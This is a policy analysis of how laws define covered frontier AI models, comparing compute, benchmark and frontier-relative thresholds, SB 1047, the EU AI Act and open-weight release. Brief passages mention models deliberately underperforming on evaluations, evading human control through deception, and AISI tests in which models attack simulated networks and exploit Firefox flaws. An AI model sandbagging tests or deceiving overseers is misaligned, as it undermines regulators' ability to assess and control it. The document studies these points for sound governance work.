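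If a fixed threshold comes to cover small open models, that is a reason to object to it only when the threshold measures something other than danger. Everyone in the discussion more or less accepted that 70% on MMLU was such a threshold.

Part of the critics' argument still holds if the threshold includes a safety margin. Regulators rarely want to wait until a model is dangerous, and Larsen deliberately set the threshold well below that point. Any model between the threshold and the point of danger is therefore covered despite being harmless, however carefully the regulator chose the test. A wider margin covers more of these models, and their number grows as costs fall. In 2023, the margin looked narrower when measured in compute than in capabilities. One commenter agreed that the capabilities of GPT-3.5, which scored about 70%, were very far from dangerous, but put a 5% chance on catastrophic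 risk from a model trained with only 1,000 times as much compute.

An ability that was alarming when new may also matter less once defenses have improved or stronger models are widely available. That would justify raising the threshold for a particular danger after examining it, but it does not show that small models are harmless as a class.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes compute thresholds, calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" of audits and reports on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. This is true for harmless models. But if a student's model can help make a virus, the cost of an audit is a reason to find a cheaper safeguard, and hardly a reason to exempt the model. Several commenters in 2023 doubted that any agency could enforce licenses for fine-tuning, which is a more serious problem that no choice of test can solve.

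### General benchmarks and tests for specific dangers

Lawmakers who want a threshold to mark danger need a different test. Executive Order 14110 partly adopted one. Its broad definition covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold. In theory, such a definition can exclude a highly capable model that is demonstrably low-risk. But it is harder to determine whether a model meets the definition than to count operations, and the order itself relied on a threshold of 10²⁶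 operations to decide who had to report.

AI companies use thresholds of this kind in their own safety policies. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds for specific dangers in every policy in the first group it studied.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the most developed tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses two sets. The first has 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse engineering. They range from 18 tasks that suit someone with a technical background but little security experience to eight that require at least ten years in the field. A model gets five attempts at each task. The second set has simulated networks that the model must attack from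 start to finish without help. An attack on one of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

A government can reasonably worry about a model that completes such an attack. But the networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

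General benchmarks cost less and anyone can run them, but they make a poor legal boundary when a point or two decides whether a model is covered. Llama 2 scored 1.1 points below the Center's threshold. Bleys noted that GPT-4 reached 89% on MMLU with careful prompting and allowance for errors in the test. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, cites a review of widely used benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A statute that sets a score would also have to specify the prompts, the number of attempts and the version of the test.

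The two kinds of test also give different results for the same models. On general indexes, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came close to the leading closed models of a few months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

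Danger tests cover only the dangers someone has already thought of. AISI warns that its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities, so a law would need separate tests for biology, deception and any danger identified later. A general benchmark may pick out a model that is unusually capable in ways nobody has tested. This is the best argument for Larsen's broad definition, and Heim and Koessler make the same argument for using compute as a first filter. It supports light duties such as notifying the government, but 70% on MMLU was too weak a reason for a duty as heavy as requiring a license to train a model.

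### The changing definitions in SB 1047

The same argument arose in 2024 over California's SB 1047, a bill that could have become law. Its sponsors first tried to make sure it covered capable models trained with little compute. After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the sponsors tried to avoid covering models that were cheap to train.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, as measured by commonly used benchmarks of general performance. This second criterion worked as a fixed capability threshold, tied to 2024 technology so that better algorithms could not make it obsolete.

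The wording had two problems. First, it was based on the performance one could expect from a quantity of compute, not on how the finished model performed. A developer could therefore apply it before training, but a badly trained model would be covered along with a good one of the same size. Second, the reference model did not exist. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer, and the three models that Epoch AI now places above 10²⁶ all came out in 2025. Developers would have had to guess the reference model's scores and compare their plans with those.

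Today's scores give a rough idea of which models the clause would have covered. The best model of late 2024 was OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI scores at about 143 on its capabilities index. A generous assumption is that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations that year would have done as well. On that assumption, the clause would have covered DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025 that scores 146 and was trained with just 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, one twenty-fourth of the numerical threshold. It would also have covered Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters and uses three billion of them at a time, though Qwen's margin is within the error of the estimate. GPT-5 would have been covered too, although Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

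The clause would thus have kept GPT-5 inside the law, as its drafters wanted, and brought in a growing number of small models, as its critics feared. This raises the same question as in 2023, whether such small models should be covered. Like MMLU, the clause measured general performance, so it could not distinguish a small model with dangerous skills from one that was good at mathematics.

Amendments in the State Assembly replaced the clause with a minimum training cost. The final version covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, thresholds well above ordinary fine-tuning. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but only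 the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

In the May version, a model was covered if it met either condition, so the second condition added models. The final text required both, so the second condition could only exclude models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the $100 million floor changed nothing at first, on the view that 10²⁶ operations already cost more than that. If Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of about $70 million is right, the floor narrowed the bill from the start.

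Either way, the floor would have risen as chips improved. If $100 million bought 10²⁶ operations in 2024 and chips went on improving by 49% a year, the same sum would buy about 1.1 × 10²⁷ in 2030. The effective threshold would rise elevenfold in six years, so the compute figure in the bill would hardly matter, and models just below the threshold would gain from both more compute and better algorithms. Such a rule would not cover small open models. But it would also give the state no authority over a cheap model that could help someone attack a power grid, even if tests had shown that it could. The final text also excludes GPT-5 and every open-weight model with a known compute estimate.

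### How soon open-weight models catch up

How much this matters depends on how long open-weight models take to match the few companies that reach a capability first. If they took ten years, a fixed threshold would cover only large developers for most of the time a law was in force. Researchers have measured this delay in several ways since 2025, and it is usually well under a year.

Epoch AI estimated the four-month lag by comparing models for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It used a lenient standard, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months.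 The top score on this index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the average gap of eight points equals about seven months of progress, which also suggests that four months is on the low side.

Epoch AI gives two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* analyses about 110 cases, across 17 benchmarks, in which an open model passed a score that a closed model had passed earlier. It finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide for a regulator, who would want to use questions that developers have not seen.

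These studies measure how long a given capability level takes to spread, rather than how far open models are behind the best closed model today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the difference. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. For a fixed threshold, the time to spread is the measure that matters, because the threshold stays the same while models advance past it.

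The delay is similar or slightly longer for cyber capabilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It got as far in the simulated attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so they may be a little more capable than the results show.

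AISI also cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on its cyber index. AISI and Epoch AI used different methods, so their results don't establish that the gap is widening.

Either figure is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. The figures also bear on the claim that small developers' models are harmless. In a report from the same month, Epoch AI describes using GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users, and the model turned those fixes into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is too big for a hobbyist's computer, but anyone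 with rented hardware can run it. A fixed threshold for offensive cyber ability that covered this model would be serving its purpose.

### Gaming computers

Capabilities reach home computers almost as quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, matched the best performance of any model 6 to 12 months earlier. The table below gives four cases from its data on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

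| Leading closed model | Score | First small open model to match it | Score | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (November 2023) | 42% | Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024) | 47% | 10.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 47% | Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024) | 47% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 49% | QwQ-32B-Preview (November 2024) | 56% | 6.5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 75% | EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 74% | 7.3 |

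The last case falls one point short of a match. Developers of small models often tune them to particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI expects the lag in everyday use to be somewhat longer than on benchmarks. A model that answers science questions as well as o1 may still be much worse at long, multi-step tasks. This is another reason to use tests that resemble the dangerous tasks, such as AISI's simulated attacks.

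Training compute shows the same pattern. Google's Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from June 2024, scores 120 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 122 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and their error ranges overlap. Gemma took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, one fiftieth as much as GPT-4. If the Center for AI Policy had ignored Llama 2 and set its threshold at the level of the world's best model, a model that fits on a gaming graphics card would have reached it within about a year.

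### The falling price of a fixed capability

Using a given capability also becomes cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given score falls about five- to tenfold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. The price of a whole benchmark run is the more useful measure, because a reasoning model may have a low price per token but use many tokens.

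AISI's cyber tests show how much of the fall comes from open-weight models. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did worse on the long simulated attacks, so its low price was less of an advantage there.

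Lower token prices don't affect whether a model meets a compute threshold, but they can push an unchanged model over a capability threshold. A model's score depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow task and 100 million for each simulated attack, and models generally got further into the attack as they used more. If prices fall tenfold, a criminal with the same budget can afford ten times as many attempts, and a model that failed the test at last year's prices may pass it at this year's. A statute that fixes a level of capability therefore has to fix a budget as well. A budget set in tokens will gradually understate what an attacker can afford, while a budget set in dollars means the same published model can be below the threshold at release and above it a year later.

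## Thresholds set relative to the most advanced models

A frontier-relative threshold covers the leading models and stops covering them as they fall behind. It can compare models by training compute, where the frontier is the largest training run so far, or by performance, where the frontier is the most capable model. Such thresholds take four forms: a fraction of the largest run, a percentage of the best performance, a fixed number of top models, and the EU AI Act's test of whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models.

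### A fraction of the largest training run

Heim and Koessler describe two ways to make a compute threshold move by itself. Lawmakers could tie it to the largest training run at any given time, or set it an order of magnitude below that run. In general, the law covers a model trained with *c* operations at time *t* if

*c* ≥ *f* × *C*(*t*)

where *C*(*t*) is the compute of the largest run up to that time and *f* is a fraction written into the statute. If the largest run starts at *C*₀ and grows by a factor of *g* each year, the threshold after *t* years is *f* × *C*₀ × *g*ᵗ.

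Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP at first, this amount grows fourfold a year, a little slower than the recent trend, and the threshold is set at one tenth of it. A company publishes the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half as much as the largest run at the time.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Does the law cover the open model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | Yes |
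| 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | No |

If growth is smooth, the threshold rises above the open model's compute after about 14 months. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the model throughout.

If a model's training compute was a share *s* of the largest run's when it was released, the model falls below the threshold log(*s*/*f*) / log(*g*) years later. For the leader, *s* is 1, which gives about 20 months in this example. A lower *f* keeps a leading model under the law for longer. At the same growth rate, the law would cover the leader for six months with a threshold of one half, and for 40 months with a threshold of one hundredth. If the largest runs stopped growing, no model would ever fall below the threshold after being covered.

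The compute used in the largest training runs grows in jumps. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and published the weights in July 2024, when the largest known runs took around 5 × 10²⁵. A threshold of one-tenth of the largest known run, or 5 × 10²⁴, would have covered it. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10²⁵ and exempted Llama from the law, even though Llama had not changed.

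That outcome depends on the law comparing each model with the frontier continuously. If the law made the comparison only once, at release, it would have continued to cover Llama permanently, and only newer models would have benefited from the higher threshold. Heim and Koessler add that, as regulators learn which models are risky, they should be able to adjust even a threshold that moves automatically.

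The United States briefly had a threshold that could rise with the compute of the most advanced open-weight model. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule exempted any model that took less compute than the most advanced open-weight model. Published weights were also exempt, because US export controls do not apply to published technology. Models built on published weights were exempt unless the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

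Under this design, the threshold rises only once anyone can download a model of similar size, so a large advance by a closed company doesn't exempt its competitors. This provision probably never raised the threshold, since no open-weight model with a public estimate has passed 10²⁶ operations. The entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as defunct.

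### A percentage of the best performance

In the 2023 LessWrong debate, Bleys thought a threshold of 70% on MMLU was far too low and suggested defining it only as a percentage of the best model's performance. If the best score at time *t* is *S*(*t*) and the percentage is *p*, the law would cover every model that scores at least *p* × *S*(*t*).

A government agency would choose the metrics and percentages once a year for the following year, and at short notice in an emergency. It would first consult academics, open-source developers and the big laboratories, which Bleys suggested defining as those that had invested more than $100 million in AI compute. The agency could also supplement this relative rule with fixed thresholds by listing well-defined, clearly measurable capabilities that would bring a model under the law automatically. The proposal was meant to regulate only developers at the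 real frontier.

Bleys made the suggestion tentatively and saw no existential danger in the language models of the time, because Bleys thought the way they worked prevented them from planning or pursuing objectives. If that was right, exempting every model below the frontier created no such danger. That view is harder to defend now that language models can carry out long simulated attacks on computer networks without help. The reserve list now looks like the more important half of the proposal, because a model that has fallen far behind the leader may still have an ability on the list.

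### A fixed number of top models

Epoch AI, for its own statistics, calls a model a frontier model if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. The threshold for a new model is therefore the compute of the fifth-largest training run.

A single enormous run has little effect on a ranking, because it moves every other model down by only one place. But a ranking doesn't account for how far apart the models are. If six companies train nearly identical models, the law leaves one out by a trivial margin, and if two companies pull far ahead, the law still covers three models that are nowhere near them. A ranking also counts models instead of developers. By public estimates, xAI holds the top two places with Grok 4 and Grok-3, and a company that released several large models in a row could push its competitors off the list. A legislature could avoid that by counting only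 the largest model from each developer.

A top-five rule also doesn't limit the law to five models. If a model keeps its status after newer ones overtake it, as in Epoch AI's definition, the total keeps growing. It grows fastest when compute is rising quickly and nearly every large release enters the top five.

### "Match or exceed" in the EU AI Act

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that "the most advanced models" must refer to a set that changes over time, because if lawmakers had meant the best models of a particular date, they would have named the date for legal certainty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) likewise state that the required level should change over time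 as capabilities increase and risks evolve.

The Act thus uses a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to presume that a model meets a standard that changes as the most advanced models improve. To rebut this presumption, a provider can submit benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. It won't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses a risk that the provider has to keep managing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

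The guidelines don't describe a way for a model to automatically lose its classification when newer models overtake it. If the European Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the provider can request a reassessment after six months. But a provider that wants to rebut the compute presumption presents its arguments with the notification. Under the procedure as the Commission describes it, the moving standard mainly helps new models that are behind the frontier when their providers notify the Commission.

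How far behind a model must be is a harder question, because the Act doesn't say how many models count as "the most advanced". Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out a way to measure it for the Commission's research service. They collected the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, the most difficult level of a mathematics test called MATH, and HumanEval, a programming test. They then applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. They interpret this combination as general capability. With each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it is

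Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator picks a reference model on the border of the most advanced group, and that model's score becomes the threshold. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99. A model with 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA, 50% on MATH and 88% on HumanEval scores 0.93, which is below the threshold. If its GPQA result were 50%, it would score 1.10 and count as having high-impact capabilities.

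To limit testing, Hobbhahn and colleagues would require no further tests of a model that scored below, for example, 65% on the first test, MMLU-Pro. Every six months, the regulator would drop any benchmark on which the best three models were within one percentage point of the maximum. It would also reset the threshold to separate the least capable of the most advanced models from the best of the rest. Models that fell below the new threshold would no longer be classed among the most advanced.

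The method gives a clear answer once a reference model is chosen, but Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator. GPT-4o was more than a year old when they published. They mention o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as other possible references, and either would exempt many more models. "Match or exceed" can therefore be a wide rule or a very narrow one, depending on the choice of reference model, which can't be settled statistically.

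### How many models each rule covers

The main attraction of a relative rule is that it should keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning, whose forecast for the European threshold appeared earlier, also compared fixed and relative compute thresholds. They used the 2017 to 2023 releases in Epoch AI's database of notable models to model how training compute might be distributed across models released from 2024 to 2028, then counted the models above each threshold.

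"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, 81 of them with more than 10²⁶. If the threshold instead covers models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date, the forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

The counts for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, while the count for the relative threshold is annual, so they aren't directly comparable. At 14 to 16 models a year, the relative threshold would capture about 60 over four years. If models drop out once the threshold passes them, the law would cover at most about 25 at any time, because at fourfold annual growth even the largest model would stay above the threshold for only 20 months.

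The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run is stable because it depends only on the size of the other runs relative to the largest. If every run's compute grows fourfold in a year, the number doesn't change. But a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers models further below the largest run each year. When the largest run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, only that run meets the threshold. After a year of fourfold growth, any model trained with at least a quarter of the largest run's compute meets it, and after two years, any model with at least a sixteenth.

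Data from past years suggest a lower number than the forecast, though they are only a rough check. Epoch AI also counted the notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute and found a median of three a year since 2010. By extending the trend, which is weak, it expects 11 in 2030, with extreme scenarios of three and 56. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16 is within that range but well above the long-run median. Their higher forecast has some support from the rapid rise in the count between 2019 and 2024, as more companies began to train very large models.

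Both forecasts cover only notable, publicly known models, which probably makes fixed thresholds look better than they are. Epoch AI's database includes most of the largest models but misses many smaller ones, so the forecasts undercount models above a fixed threshold by more as that threshold falls further behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning's historical data also end before developers began using large amounts of compute to train models to reason, a change that may have altered how compute is spread across models.

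### Percentages of a benchmark score

A model with 80% of the best score doesn't have 80% of the best model's capability. MMLU has four answer options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%, which is more than a quarter of the 89% that Bleys reported for GPT-4 in 2023.

A threshold set at 80% of GPT-4's score would have been 71%, almost exactly the level Bleys objected to. It could never have risen above 80%, because no model can score above 100%, and Bleys thought Llama models might pass 80% within six months. Once the best models approach the maximum score, the relative threshold becomes a fixed one, and weaker models pass it year after year.

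New benchmarks have the opposite problem. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. An 80% rule would have set the threshold below 0.8%, so which models the law covered would have depended on a few tenths of a percentage point. If a later model scored 80%, the March leader would have about an eightieth of the best score, but the gap in general ability would probably be much smaller.

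The testing procedure can matter as much as the benchmark. For example, one model might score 70% on a test's standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to that model, while a rival scores 79% on the standard setup. If the regulator accepted only standard results, the rival would lead, and a threshold of 80% of the best score would be about 63%. If the regulator also accepted adapted results, the threshold would be 80%, and the rival would be exempt.

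Combining many benchmarks into an index solves the ceiling problem, but percentages of a score are still meaningless if the index's zero is arbitrary. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scores 150 and Gemma 2 9B, the small open model that fits on a gaming graphics card, scores 120. Gemma's score is 80% of GPT-5's, although the gap amounts to about two years of progress. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, that figure would rise to 88% without any change in the models. The formula of Hobbhahn and colleagues also has an arbitrary zero, since a model with average results scores about zero.

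A distance in points works better on such an index. The law could cover every model within *d* points of the best. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a distance of seven points corresponds to about six months of progress. Lawmakers could also define the rule by time, covering any model at least as capable as the best model of six months earlier. Either way, the regulator has to keep its index comparable from year to year while it replaces benchmarks that have become too easy.

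### Finding the frontier

To apply any of these rules, regulators need to know which model is the most advanced, and that model may not be public. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Article 3(64) refers to "recorded" capabilities, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The Commission will therefore probably compare new models with those already on the market.

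If the regulator leaves unreleased models out, the threshold lags behind the real frontier, and a company can keep it low by holding back its best model. If the regulator includes them, it may exempt the most capable model the public can use because a company has a stronger one it hasn't released. In either case, a regulator trying to detect new dangers early has good reason to want to know about unreleased models.

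Even for public models, the data are too poor to set a legal threshold. Epoch AI's database has a known training compute for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Its figure for Grok 4, the largest run, is speculative. *Frontier training compute* (Poleg) charts the highest estimate to date over time and warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models can change. If Epoch AI halved its figure for Grok 4, Grok 3 would become the largest run, and a one-tenth threshold would fall from 5 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it halved both figures, the threshold would fall to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the law would again cover models that had become exempt.

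A compute-relative rule therefore needs compulsory reporting, which the EU already has in part. A provider that notifies the European Commission of a model above the threshold must give its training compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated this. The Commission could calculate a relative threshold from these reports, but other companies could not check it unless the Commission published the leader's compute figure.

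### One very large training run

With a one-tenth threshold, a training run more than ten times larger than any other would exempt every competing model. In 2025, such a rule would have come close to exempting GPT-5. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵, a little below GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. If xAI had used 40% more compute for Grok 4, the threshold would have been 7 × 10²⁵ and the rule would have exempted GPT-5, even though it scores three points higher than Grok 4 on the capabilities index.

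A company is unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a model just to exempt its competitors from the law's requirements. It has more reason to want its own smaller models exempt. If a developer trained one very large model and a dozen smaller ones, it would have to meet the requirements for the large model, but that model's compute would raise the threshold above the smaller ones. One of the exempt models could be a distilled version of the large one that is nearly as capable.

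This is less likely if the threshold is based on a lower-ranked training run. The third-largest run with a public estimate is Claude Opus 4's, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at one tenth of that would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and no single company could move it far with one model. However, the law would cover more models, and the threshold would adjust more slowly when the frontier really did advance.

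Under a performance-based rule, a company near the threshold has a reason to make its model look worse. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that it could weaken the model on every benchmark, weaken it only on the one that lowers the overall score most, or give it poor tools when testing it on long tasks. They would prohibit training on the test questions and use the regulator's own results if those were better. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers read them as a sign of a bad product.

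This deterrent is fairly convincing for a company that sells access to its model. It is weaker for a developer that can advertise other benchmarks, and regulators would need to run their own tests to catch a developer doing this. Developers could also underperform deliberately to stay below a fixed capability threshold. But only a relative rule makes competitors' obligations depend on the leader's results. If the leader underperforms, the threshold falls and the law covers more competitors.

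### Planning a training run

A developer that starts training today doesn't know where a relative threshold will be when the model is finished. In the earlier example, the threshold rises from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one year. A company that begins a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of that year would have to secure the model's weights and plan safety tests, but by the time it released the model, the law would no longer apply to it.

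The threshold is a fraction of the largest training run to date, which can only get larger. A developer whose planned compute is below the threshold when training starts will therefore still be below it when training ends, unless the regulator corrects an estimate or changes the fraction. Developers may waste effort preparing for duties that never apply to them, but duties shouldn't apply to them unexpectedly.

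Developers may, however, delay a release until the threshold has risen enough to exempt their model. The open model in the example, with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is covered by the law if its developer releases it after 12 months and exempt after 14. Waiting two months could cost a company less than an expensive audit. A law that fixed each model's threshold on the day its training began would remove the incentive to delay release and give developers certainty, though they could still gain by postponing training.

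Performance-based rules are harder to plan for, because a developer has to predict both its own model's score and the best score at the time of release. The European Commission accepts forecasts based on scaling laws, but in 2024 Heim and Koessler considered forecasts of capabilities highly unreliable because forecasters disagreed so much. Bleys's yearly schedule would help, because developers would know the metrics and percentages in advance. The EU avoids most of the difficulty by using a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for notification, so only the argument for an exemption depends on the moving standard. Providers have to estimate their total compute before the main training run starts, track it afterwards, and notify the Commission if they expect to reach the threshold.

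### Small models close to the frontier

A small model that performs almost as well as the most advanced models can meet a relative threshold based on capability but not one based on compute. The table compares several models' training compute with that of Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, and their scores on the capabilities index with GPT-5.5's score of about 158.

| Model | Weights | Share of largest run | Points behind GPT-5.5 | Within a tenth of largest run | Within 14 points of GPT-5.5 |
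|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Closed | 100% | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 13% | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| o4-mini | Closed | Under 2% | 11 | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 1.2% | 10 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 1.9% | 8 | No | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open | 0.1% | 38 | No | No |

The compute rule exempts Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by a wide margin. DeepSeek's developers would have needed five times as much compute to reach the threshold. A capability rule that applies to models within 14 points of the frontier, about a year of progress, covers both, along with the closed models. A seven-point distance would exempt every model in the table, including GPT-5.

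Distillation can widen the split. If it worked as well for Grok 4 as it did for DistilBERT, a student model distilled from Grok 4 would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, less than a third of the one-tenth threshold, and perform nearly as well as Grok 4. DistilBERT is an old and much smaller model, so the ratio may not hold for Grok 4. Maldonado mentions other ways to get a cheap model from an expensive one, such as pruning, which removes parameters, and quantization, which stores them with less precision.

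*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that models trained with fewer resources on smaller datasets can set a capability frontier, and criticizes compute thresholds for encouraging the belief that only large models can. A compute-relative rule would exempt a small model that set the frontier while covering weaker models with larger training runs. Under a "match or exceed" rule, the small model would be one of the models that define the standard, regardless of who developed it or whether its weights were public.

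Maldonado favors a moving definition based on capabilities, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop with industry, and hopes it will keep the law focused on a small number of models. It would do so only if few models are close to the leaders. Public estimates put the best open-weight models eight points behind the best closed ones on average in early 2026. A capability rule with a distance of seven points would have exempted the typical leading open model by one point, which is less than the uncertainty in many of the scores. If open developers closed the gap by even a month or two, that rule would cover their best models, while a compute-relative rule would keep exempting them as long as they trained with a small fraction of the leader's compute.

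## What happens when the weights are released

A closed model runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block a user, correct a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control. People who have downloaded them can keep running the model on their own machines, even without an internet connection and even after the original files are deleted.

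Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open release that more than 200 companies have signed, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. This is a problem for any threshold rule, because a threshold only determines which developers have duties. If a developer can no longer carry out a duty, applying the law to its model achieves little.

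### Which duties survive

Some duties outlast publication and others lose their purpose:

| Duty | Closed model after release | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records and publish reports | Possible | Possible |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Possible, and the developer can act on the results | Possible, but existing copies stay as they are |
| Protect the weights from theft | Possible | Pointless |
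| Monitor use and block misusers | Possible | Only on the developer's own service |
| Correct faults | Possible for all users | Only in a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | Only from the developer's own site and servers |
| Report serious incidents | Possible | Possible if the developer hears of them |

Lawmakers sometimes draft bills that avoid this problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down or cut off its customers in a crisis. Nobody could build such a switch into published weights, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, that the bill applies only to models that a company hosts.

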